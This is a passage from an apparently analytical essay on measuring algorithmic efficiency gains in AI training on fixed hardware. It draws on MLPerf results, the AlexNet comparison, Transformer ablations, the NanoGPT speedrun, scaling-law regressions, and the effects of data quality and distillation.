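Later versions of FlashAttention have had less wasted time to recover. The fourth version was out by 2026, and *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) adapts it to 4-bit numbers. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) rewrote a program that used the fourth version's design and made it 7.3% faster on average on the same B200 GPU. The program's matrix multiplications already ran so efficiently that softmax and data movement inside the chip had become the main limits on its speed.

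### Software gains on unchanged hardware

To isolate what software adds, a researcher has to compare runs that use the same model, the same number format, and the same type and number of chips. MLPerf Training, a benchmark that companies enter about twice a year, makes this possible. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs it, requires entrants in the "closed" division to use the same model. MLCommons also averages several runs after dropping the fastest and slowest, but its *MLPerf Training* page still gives an uncertainty of roughly 5% for language models.

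The longest clean series comes from NVIDIA's training of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 512 H100s. Speeds marked "about" are calculated from NVIDIA's published ratios.

| Round | Speed relative to June 2023 | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of dense 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (v3.0) | 1 | about 710 | 36% |
| November 2023 (v3.1) | about 1.1 | 797 | 40% |
| June 2024 (v4.0) | 1.27 | 904 | 46% |
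| November 2024 (v4.1) | 1.3 | about 925 | 47% |

The chips gained 27% in the first year from faster 8-bit programs, a better version of FlashAttention and more overlap between calculation and communication. About 4% came from moving electrical power within each chip from its cache memory to its arithmetic units. The last round added too little to distinguish from chance. In a separate test, the time to adapt the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to a new task on eight H100s also barely changed between the last two rounds, falling from just over 28 minutes to 27.9.

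Newer chips have shown similar gains. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) reports that training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 512 GB300s took 5.2 minutes in November 2025 and 4.6 in June 2026, so speed rose 12%. On a 72-GPU system, the cloud company Lambda cut the time from 14.25 minutes to 11.59, a 23% rise in speed that its *MLPerf Training v6.0* attributes to software. But the best time for adapting Llama 2 on 512 GB300s stayed at 0.40 minutes.

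A shorter training time does not always mean higher utilisation. Hewlett Packard Enterprise trained Llama 3.1 405B on one 72-GPU rack in MLPerf's "open" division, which has looser rules. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the company explains that it cut the time from 475 minutes to 50 by shortening the warm-up phase and using smaller batches. These changes reduced the training needed to reach the target, so most of the speedup should be counted as compute-equivalent gain. The speedup may also be specific to very short runs, in which warm-up takes up an unusually large share of the time.

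### The ceiling

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) that optimisations for particular hardware always have a ceiling, since utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot have fewer than one bit. He writes that they can add up to a large one-time gain but cannot keep multiplying efficiency tenfold every two years. He adds that because chips get faster and clusters get larger, a company can do a great deal of optimisation and end the year with the same utilisation.

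Byrnes guesses that tuning a fixed setup could make it 20 times as fast if the first version was crude, and perhaps three times as fast if engineers had already worked on it for many months. A commenter on the post objected that reported utilisation has varied by less than a factor of two, from 30% on a single GPU in 2019 to 39% on 32,000 H100s in 2025, with a high of 55% in between. Those figures support the Red Queen comparison well, but they provide little evidence about the factor of 20 because all the runs came from expert teams. The H100 results are a better test for a company that already employs such a team, and their gain of 1.3 is well below even the factor of three.

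A fixed fleet never has to spread its work over more chips, so it avoids a loss of speed per chip that could be considerable. NVIDIA's speed per GPU on Llama 3.1 405B fell by 15% between 512 and 5,120 GPUs. When the cloud company CoreWeave increased the number of GPUs training DeepSeek-V3 from 2,048 to 8,192, training became only 2.7 times as fast, a loss of about 31% per GPU. Some of that loss may reflect the extra training that larger batches require. With the number of chips fixed, engineers can raise utilisation with the effort they would otherwise spend keeping it from falling.

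Developers still have to adapt their software to new kinds of model. NVIDIA raised the speed of DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s by 27% in three months, from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU, because software for mixture-of-experts models still had obvious inefficiencies. The company also moved the attention calculations from 16 to 8 bits, so not all of the gain came from using more of the same peak speed.

Engineers have to redo much of the tuning when new chips arrive. In the 2025 round, 512 H100s took 269 minutes to train Llama 3.1 405B and 512 GB200s took 121. The GB200s were 2.2 times as fast, but their 8-bit peak was 2.5 times as high, so their utilisation was about 12% lower than that of the well-tuned H100s. If engineers need about a year to recover such a loss, as the H100 series suggests, a company that replaces its fleet every two years will spend half its time doing so, though it would still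 be far better off than if it had kept the H100s.

The imagined fleet of 100,000 H100s runs at 40% utilisation, so higher utilisation could multiply its useful arithmetic by at most 2.5. Reaching 60% would be an excellent result for a large run, and would multiply the fleet's useful arithmetic by 1.5. Spread over five years, that is a gain of about 8% a year.

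## Measuring algorithmic gains by experiment

A company that keeps its old chips and has already raised their utilisation can improve its models only with better methods or better data. The most direct way to measure a method's compute-equivalent gain is to train models with and without it. The researcher chooses a target loss, uses the same training data and held-out text for both methods, tunes both equally, and trains each model until it reaches the target. Both models must also use the same tokenizer, because the loss is an average per token and depends on how the text is split. The gain is the old method's FLOP divided by the new method's.

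### Equal tuning

Developers have to choose some settings themselves, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Bad settings raise the loss. Since loss falls slowly with compute, even a small rise looks like a large drop in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues fitted this curve to small Transformers, the design behind most current language models, with C as the training compute in FLOP:

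L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The second term is the avoidable loss, and lowering it by 1% takes about 11% more compute. If careless tuning left the old method's avoidable loss 5% too high, the new method would appear to have an extra gain of about 1.7x, as large as the gain from many real innovations.

A more extreme case in the same paper is its comparison of Transformers with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. An earlier study had recommended training LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to keep it from memorising a small dataset. A test model reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On the curve fitted to LSTMs, closing that gap with compute alone would take (4.6/4.0)^(1/0.067), or about 8, times as much compute. Following the old advice would have inflated the Transformer's measured advantage by that factor.

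Equal tuning therefore means searching equally hard for good settings for each method, and those settings may differ. For their larger experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, separately for each design. They still warn that better settings for the older designs may exist. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and few did the same for LSTMs.

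### Matching AlexNet

The best-known early measurement is a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, until its top five predictions included the right label 79.1% of the time. They then measured the compute that open-source versions of about a dozen later designs needed to reach the same accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the dataset. AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient of the later models, took about 6 × 10^15.

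| Model | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

Some designs learned more from each image, and others used less compute per image. GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as much compute as AlexNet for each pass through the training data, but only an eleventh as many passes.

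Tuning had a large effect too. The standard recipe cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 passes, and many models reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the measured gains often rose by a factor of two to four, although the models' final accuracy hardly changed. They made this change for every model except AlexNet. AlexNet was also within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Other choices put the newer models at a disadvantage. For example, their developers had tuned them for much higher accuracy, and the AlexNet in the comparison probably started from better initial values than the original.

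Over seven years, however, such errors barely change the annual rate. A 44-fold gain is 1.72× a year, and a 30-fold gain is 1.63×. The choice of task matters more. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer matched a model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a gain of almost 4× a year. The method also cannot measure how much progress AlexNet itself represented, because no earlier model had reached its accuracy.

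### Taking a Transformer apart

The AlexNet comparison measures whole designs, so it cannot show how much each idea contributed. Gundlach and colleagues instead started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an alternative. They tried at least three learning rates and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

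They tested the activation function (a simple curve applied to the numbers inside the network), the position encoding (which marks the order of the tokens), the normalisation (which keeps the numbers in a workable range), the learning-rate schedule, and the optimiser (the rule for updating the model's parameters based on its errors).

| Part | Newer version | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
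| Activation function | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Place of normalisation | Before each block | After each block | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Linear or inverse square root | under 1.05× |
| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD | 1.67× |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. RMSNorm and the newer schedules are more useful than the table suggests because they also make training more stable, and a company whose run fails halfway loses all the compute it has used. The models were also extremely small. A Transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, which one H100 could perform in two or three seconds at 40% utilisation.

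### Why the separate gains do not multiply

Multiplying the gains in a table like this can overestimate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building a "retro" Transformer that combined the older activation function, position encoding, normalisation and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55 times for the modern Transformer over the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. For the modern Transformer over the LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

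Nearly all the overestimate in both mismatches comes from the four later changes, since dividing 21.7 by 3.55 and 7.9 by 1.33 gives about 6 each time, which is the gain from the LSTM to the retro Transformer.

Removing one modern part from a Transformer could do more damage than that part's absence did in the original design. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because nothing else in the modern car fits it. Suppose a model with new parts A and B needs 10 units of compute to reach a given performance, a model with only one of them needs 20, and a model with neither needs 25. Removing either part alone doubles the compute, so multiplying the two gains predicts a combined gain of 4, but the true gain is 2.5.

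Starting from the old model would give the opposite error. Adding A alone reduces the compute from 25 to 20, a gain of 1.25, and so does adding B alone, so multiplying the two predicts a combined gain of only about 1.6. Adding the parts in sequence and measuring each against the model before it gives the right total. Here the gains are 1.25 and 2, which multiply to 2.5. The second part gets most of the credit only because it was added second, so even a correct total does not show how much each idea contributed.

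The size of the mismatch is less certain than its direction. The measured 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7 when they use individual training runs instead, much closer to the predicted 3.55. This may be the fairer comparison, because the separate gains also came from runs at a single size. If so, multiplying those gains overstated the combined gain from the four changes by a factor of about 1.3, rather than the 2.7 implied by the fitted curves.

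### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is the closest thing to a literal fixed-hardware experiment. Under the rules in Keller Jordan's code repository for the contest, *modded-nanogpt*, entrants use eight H100s to train a neural network as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The target matches the loss of AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from OpenAI's 2019 release. Every record includes its code and builds on earlier records, so the individual speedups multiply to give the total speedup.

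METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 NanoGPT speedrun records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). The record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in that period, a 31-fold speedup. Most of the improvement came early. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had fallen to three minutes by January 2025, stayed near that level until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months.

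METR's researcher, with help from an AI coding assistant, classified each record by where its main idea came from and how hard the idea was to find.

| Kind of change | Combined speedup | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7× | FlashAttention-3 |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | Shortcuts between layers, based on a design called U-net |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | Muon, Paired Head Attention |

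Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate produced about 21× of the 31×, which leaves about 1.5× for the deeper ideas. One record simply used a newer version of PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks. Another switched to PyTorch's new FlexAttention feature and was 30% faster. More demanding changes included growing the batch size in three stages during training and giving the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens. AI systems shared credit for four records, and METR rated none of them deep.

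Entrants mostly worked on the model's architecture at first, later on attention and dividing the work among the GPUs, and then on optimisers and the low-level programs that run on each chip. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, used a new invention, compared with a third of the later records.

A company that already uses the best published methods would have had the imported ideas from the start. The part of the speedrun's gain that resembles the company's future progress is therefore between 1.6×, counting only inventions, and about 5×, counting adaptations as well.

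### From a speedup to an annual rate

The annual rate depends heavily on the starting date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5× a year, but much of that gain was catching up. From January 2025, when the record was already down to three minutes, to March 2026, the rate was about 1.9× a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, treats the 45-minute baseline as a stand-in for the methods of 2019. Spreading the gain over the seven years since then gives about 1.6× a year, close to the AlexNet rate.

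However, the baseline was already better than OpenAI's original training program. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites an estimate that training time on fixed hardware has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, which implies that training was already about 23 times faster when the contest began. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggests how a gain of that size could have arisen. It estimates that better data, and better use of it, reduced the compute needed for the small GPT-2 about tenfold. For the largest GPT-2, it attributes a further 2.25× to higher utilisation and other gains that do not reduce FLOP. Both figures are rough because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2.

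Since entrants compete on time, a record can come from fewer operations, higher utilisation or lower precision. The speedrun has examples of all three, including an 8-bit output layer that lowers precision. In the identity for effective compute, only the savings in operations belong in the compute-equivalent gain. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that these savings explain nearly all of the speedup, with everything else contributing about 1.1×. It plausibly attributes this to the baseline, which already used FlashAttention and other efficient software. But AI models estimated the FLOP for each record from its code and logs, and the gap between time and FLOP is wider in a parallel contest with a 350-million-parameter model, so the 1.1× is best treated as rough evidence that the other gains were small.

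### What the speedrun cannot show

The model is tiny. A run takes about 10^18 FLOP, and the 100-day run on the imagined fleet of 100,000 accelerators would take about 350 million times as much. Jordan expects some of the tricks not to work on larger models. When contestants applied the improvements to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were similar but slightly smaller. This is encouraging, but that model is still far smaller than a leading one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest historical gains grew with scale, and a contest on a small model could miss such improvements.

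Entrants also tune everything to one model size, one dataset and one target loss. Lowering a single setting from 30 to 15 was enough for one record. The contest breaks the rule of equal tuning, because 36 people spent almost two years tuning the latest version and nobody gave the 45-minute baseline the same attention. Tuning the baseline equally would probably reduce the 31× gain. Narrow targets can also encourage cheating. METR reports a 1.828-second entry in a similar contest to train an image classifier on a single A100. The organisers have not accepted the entry, and it may have exploited the rules.

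As runs get shorter, fixed delays such as loading data and preparing programs for the GPU take up a larger share of the time, so saving a second on them matters more than it would in a long run. Prime Intellect describes a separate speedrun track for optimisers, in which entrants compete on the number of training steps rather than time. Counting steps removes the effects of the chip and its software, but it doesn't account for any extra arithmetic a method does in each step.

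The records also leave out failed ideas. The compute spent on them would matter to a company with a fixed fleet, where experiments take chip time away from training. The AlexNet study has the same limitation, because its 44-fold gain does not include the compute spent on the automated search that helped to design EfficientNet.

### From the speedrun to large models

At least one invention from the speedrun has proved useful at a much larger scale. Muon, which Jordan and his collaborators introduced in the third record, is an optimiser for the matrices that hold most of a Transformer's parameters. An ordinary update tends to change a matrix a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Muon makes the changes roughly equal in every direction, using the Newton–Schulz method, which consists of matrix multiplications and therefore runs well on GPUs. In its simplest form, the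 method repeatedly replaces the update X with

1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. If X has a strength of 0.5 in some direction, three repetitions raise it to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98, while a strength of 1 stays at 1. Muon uses a faster variant.

According to METR, the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon. Their decision is good evidence that the method works at scale, but measuring the size of the gain there would require an equally well-tuned large run with an older optimiser, which would be expensive. Karpathy's nanochat, a low-cost program for training small chatbots, also includes many improvements taken from the speedrun, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026).

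### Older software on fixed machines

Programmers have measured other kinds of software on fixed hardware for much longer. In one test from METR's August review, every development version of the chess program Stockfish plays the same opponent on the same machine. Stockfish gained about 675 points on the Elo scale of playing strength between 2013 and 2026, or about 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. A player with a 50-point lead is expected to score about 57%.

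Speed gains have slowed in Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems. Hernandez and Brown cite an analysis by the company's chief executive in which such programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. Gurobi's four annual releases from 2022 to 2025 increased its speed by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%, or about 1.4× in total. The two series use different sets of problems, and the executive had a reason to choose flattering ones, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

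In all these cases, including the speedrun, only the test machine was fixed. Researchers could use more and faster computers over the years to look for improvements, which a company with a fixed fleet could not do to the same extent.

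## Estimating algorithmic gains from published models

Experiments on models that train in minutes are a limited guide to training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and controlled comparisons at that size would cost too much. Researchers therefore also use already released models to estimate algorithmic gains. For each model, they need the training compute, a measure of capability and the release date. This approach covers the large models people use, but methods, data and compute all changed together, so researchers have to separate their effects afterwards.

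### Tracking the least compute

The simpler method fixes a level of capability and records each model that reaches it with less compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to those records gives the annual gain. If the record for a given test score falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in a year, the gain is 10×.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. He took capability scores from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and fitted a line at each of several score levels. The median line fell 16× a year, and an average that he weighted by judgement fell 57× a year.

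Each line rests on only a few models, so the results vary widely. Epoch AI points out that one of Scher's score levels implied a gain of 30,000× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to ten overlapping capability bands and finds gains from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. As an example of how the method can fail, the paper notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that gap as one month of progress gives a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year, when it mostly reflects a difference between two companies.

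### Fitting a scaling law

The other method uses every model in the dataset, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and added the date Y to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year (Y − Y₀))

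As before, E is the unavoidable loss and the two fractions are the avoidable errors. The exponential factors shrink those errors as the year gets later than a reference year Y₀, even if N and D stay the same. A later model therefore behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. These "effective" parameters grow at a rate of α_year/α a year, and effective data at a rate of β_year/β.

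Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the equation to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or grew 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.4×). Across the ten best versions, the median was similar but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which means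 much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of equation.

The date terms pick up anything that improved with time, whether or not it was an algorithm, so the paper cannot distinguish cleaner data from better use of the same data. It also extrapolates a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×, because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough for such a comparison.

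### From loss to wider capabilities

Loss on Wikipedia says little about whether a model can write software, so later studies replaced it with broader measures. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and related it to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the benefit of extra compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. The slope was estimated within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same generation differ in compute but share a training recipe. The estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual algorithmic gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

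The result is very sensitive to k. The gain is 4× a year with the slope from Llama 2 alone and 20× with the slope from Llama 3.1. The rise in b varies much less, from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year. This rise is useful to a company with a fixed fleet because it measures how much better the company's models could become with the same training compute, without converting the improvement into an equivalent increase in compute. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year overall, so on the central estimate slightly more than half of their progress did not come directly from larger training runs. GPT-5 scored 1.05 units higher than GPT-4, which was released nearly two and a half years earlier. At 0.3 units a year, the same improvement would take three and a half years.

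*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon, the time a person takes on software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its formula divides the growth rate of the time horizon by the horizon's sensitivity to training compute, then subtracts the growth rate of compute. As a rough calculation, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year. The paper's sensitivity is about 0.454, which means that doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. Dividing gives 2.62, and subtracting 1.39 for compute that grows fourfold a year leaves 1.23, an algorithmic gain of 3.4× a year. The paper's own estimate is 3.5×. The sensitivity comes from only two families of models, and a value of 0.40 would raise the result of the rough calculation to 4.9×.

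### The estimates side by side

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) accounts for differences between developers as well as between years. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Progress shared by all developers multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period, or by about 2 a year if the period is counted as three years.

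| Source | Method | Data | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling law with date terms | 231 models, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.8–6.4×; later recalculated as 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability against compute | Three Llama generations for the slope; leading models, mostly from 2023 on | 6× | 1–50× across Llama generations |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Simple regression on compute and date | Same scale of capability | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
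| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Least compute | Ten bands of capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× across bands |
| MIRI | Least compute | Models from 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) | Scher's overall guess is 20×, 2–200× (80%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon against compute | METR's tests; two model families for the slope | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | Regression with effects for year and developer | 809 models, 2022–2025 | About 2× | – |
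| Epoch AI | Judgement after reviewing earlier estimates | Published literature | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The last row is a guess by Anson Ho, who led two of the earlier studies. His 10× figure includes post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or a better reasoner. He says his guess might change from day to day. The 3× figure is best read as a historical estimate for pretraining up to 2023.

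The eight estimates in the table are not fully independent, since several use Epoch AI's figures for training compute. Estimates can also agree by coincidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3× a year, but from falling inference prices. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that this figure and the similar ones for training measure different things, and that distillation explains most of the fall in prices.

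### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Most of these studies measure the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is improvement in the best available model. A developer with a fixed fleet can benefit from both, but to keep improving its best model it needs frontier progress that doesn't depend on larger training runs.

Suppose the company's largest run takes 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the catch-up rate is 16× a year. A year later the company could reproduce its best model with about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and use the remaining 94% of the compute for experiments or serving customers. But a full-size run with the new methods might not match a run 16 times as large with the old ones. The new methods might require the existing model as a teacher, or they might work only on smaller models, since Gundlach and colleagues found that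 gains can vary with scale.

Catching up is also easier for other reasons. The second company to reach a capability already knows it is possible, and may be able to read how the first company did it. It can also train on text written by the first company's model. A company with a fixed fleet in a growing industry would have this advantage, because its rivals could keep training larger models for it to learn from. If the whole world's supply of chips were fixed, nobody could add chips to train a larger model for others to learn from.

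Ho, Denain and colleagues come closest to measuring gains at the frontier. Their estimate of 6× a year comes from models that were the most capable when released. When they instead selected the models with the best methods for their compute, regardless of capability, the estimate rose to about 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. The second estimate is higher, as expected, but the difference is far too uncertain to show how much faster catching up is than advancing the frontier.

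The paper also looks directly at models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a chosen amount. Capability at a given compute rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. This median is reasonably close to the 0.3 from the paper's main method and doesn't depend on k. For a fixed fleet, 0.3 to 0.4 units a year is a better starting point than any of the compute multiples in the table.

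### Biases in the estimates

Leading companies often keep their training compute secret, so the datasets contain outsiders' guesses and over-represent models whose developers publish details. Errors in these guesses especially distort the least-compute method, because an underestimate can set a false record while an overestimate usually has no effect. As more models come out each year, the chance of a false record grows, which probably makes the measured decline in compute too steep.

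The date terms in the scaling law cause a different problem, because they rest on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that companies choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If the most skilled companies also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the effect of skill to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If skilled companies use less data because they can outperform competitors without it, the regression overestimates algorithmic progress.

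Whitfill tested this with simulated models in which the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when skill and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed skill varies between companies.

Whitfill also found a sign that the estimate from published models is too high. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' data gave an exponent β of about 0.04, but controlled experiments put it near 0.37. Since the annual rate for data efficiency is β_year/β, an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. (With the 0.28 from the version of the scaling law quoted earlier, the factor would be seven.) Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce an estimate of 3× a year to 1.13×. The full correction is hard to believe because this is well below the roughly 1.6× to 1.7× from the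 AlexNet and speedrun experiments. He calls the factor a first pass, because the two studies may differ for many other reasons.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* supports his premise. Lasting differences between companies explained 14–34% of the variation in model performance, while shared algorithmic progress explained only 3–10%. The paper's estimate of about 2× a year is therefore valuable, because its regression does not assume that companies are equally skilled. However, a single fixed effect per company would miss changes in a company's skill from year to year.

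Tuning models to well-known tests can also make progress look faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared tests whose results AI companies had published with tests that no major company had reported. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. That difference equals less than three months of progress at the frontier, but with k at 0.168 it also equals a doubling of training compute. A small amount of tuning can therefore noticeably change a compute-equivalent gain, particularly over a short period.

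The 2024 study left out the benefits of post-training. The later studies include many of those benefits but little of the compute behind them, because companies rarely publish it. If a model used 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 10^25 for post-training, counting only the pretraining would make it look twice as efficient as it was. Reasoning models also improve their test scores by using more compute for each answer, which training compute doesn't include. Epoch AI's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests.

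### Better data

A gain of 10× a year would have made DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Both are Transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences in their design could account for a gain that large. Better data probably explains much of it.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better data accounts for a large share of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 from 2023 despite having nearly the same design. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers added large amounts of artificial text containing mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which resemble the tasks used to test models. Millidge also cites the revenues of two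 data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. He acknowledges that he has no detailed evidence, and suggests testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took seven public training recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, and seven public text collections from the same years. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because loss on different training texts is not comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests.

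At the largest size, better data produced a 12.0× gain over the six years (1.51× a year), and better recipes produced a 3.7× gain (1.24× a year). Changing both together produced a gain of about 15× (1.57× a year), a third of the 44× that multiplying the separate gains would predict. The gains from data and recipes overlap when expressed in compute, as do the gains from the parts of a Transformer.

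The experiment supports Millidge for small models and easy tests, but it may not apply to large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs selective data because it can store so little, while a large one can still benefit from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times. The results also depend on the choice of test. Training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, gave worse results than training on the older and much smaller OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests few of those subjects.

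Gains from better data also have limits. Most of the newer collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering that archive repeatedly must eventually stop helping. Companies can pay experts to write new material or have models generate it, but Patel and Han did not test either, and generating text takes chip time.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

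Distillation can make training appear to need less compute than it does, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capability and took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That is a gain of about 33× if BERT's own training is left out, but including it brings the total to 1.03 times the compute of BERT alone, so there is no gain.

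The right figure depends on whether the company already has a teacher model. If it has already trained one and uses it to serve customers, the 3% figure is right for each new student, because training the teacher takes no additional compute. If it has to train a teacher just to make students, the saving disappears unless it makes many of them. The same problem arises when a large model generates training text for a smaller one, since few published figures include the compute used to generate that text.

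Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by excluding models known to be distilled. Including those models changed the estimated annual gain only from 6× to 5×. This is weak evidence against distillation explaining all of the fast progress, because companies often do not say whether they distilled a model, and many recent models were trained on unknown amounts of synthetic text. The models counted as undistilled may therefore also owe much of their performance to larger teacher models.

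### Models with similar compute

Comparing an old and a new model trained with similar compute avoids many of these statistical assumptions. This gives a closer estimate of what a fixed fleet could achieve than any regression does, although it still compares whole training recipes rather than single methods.

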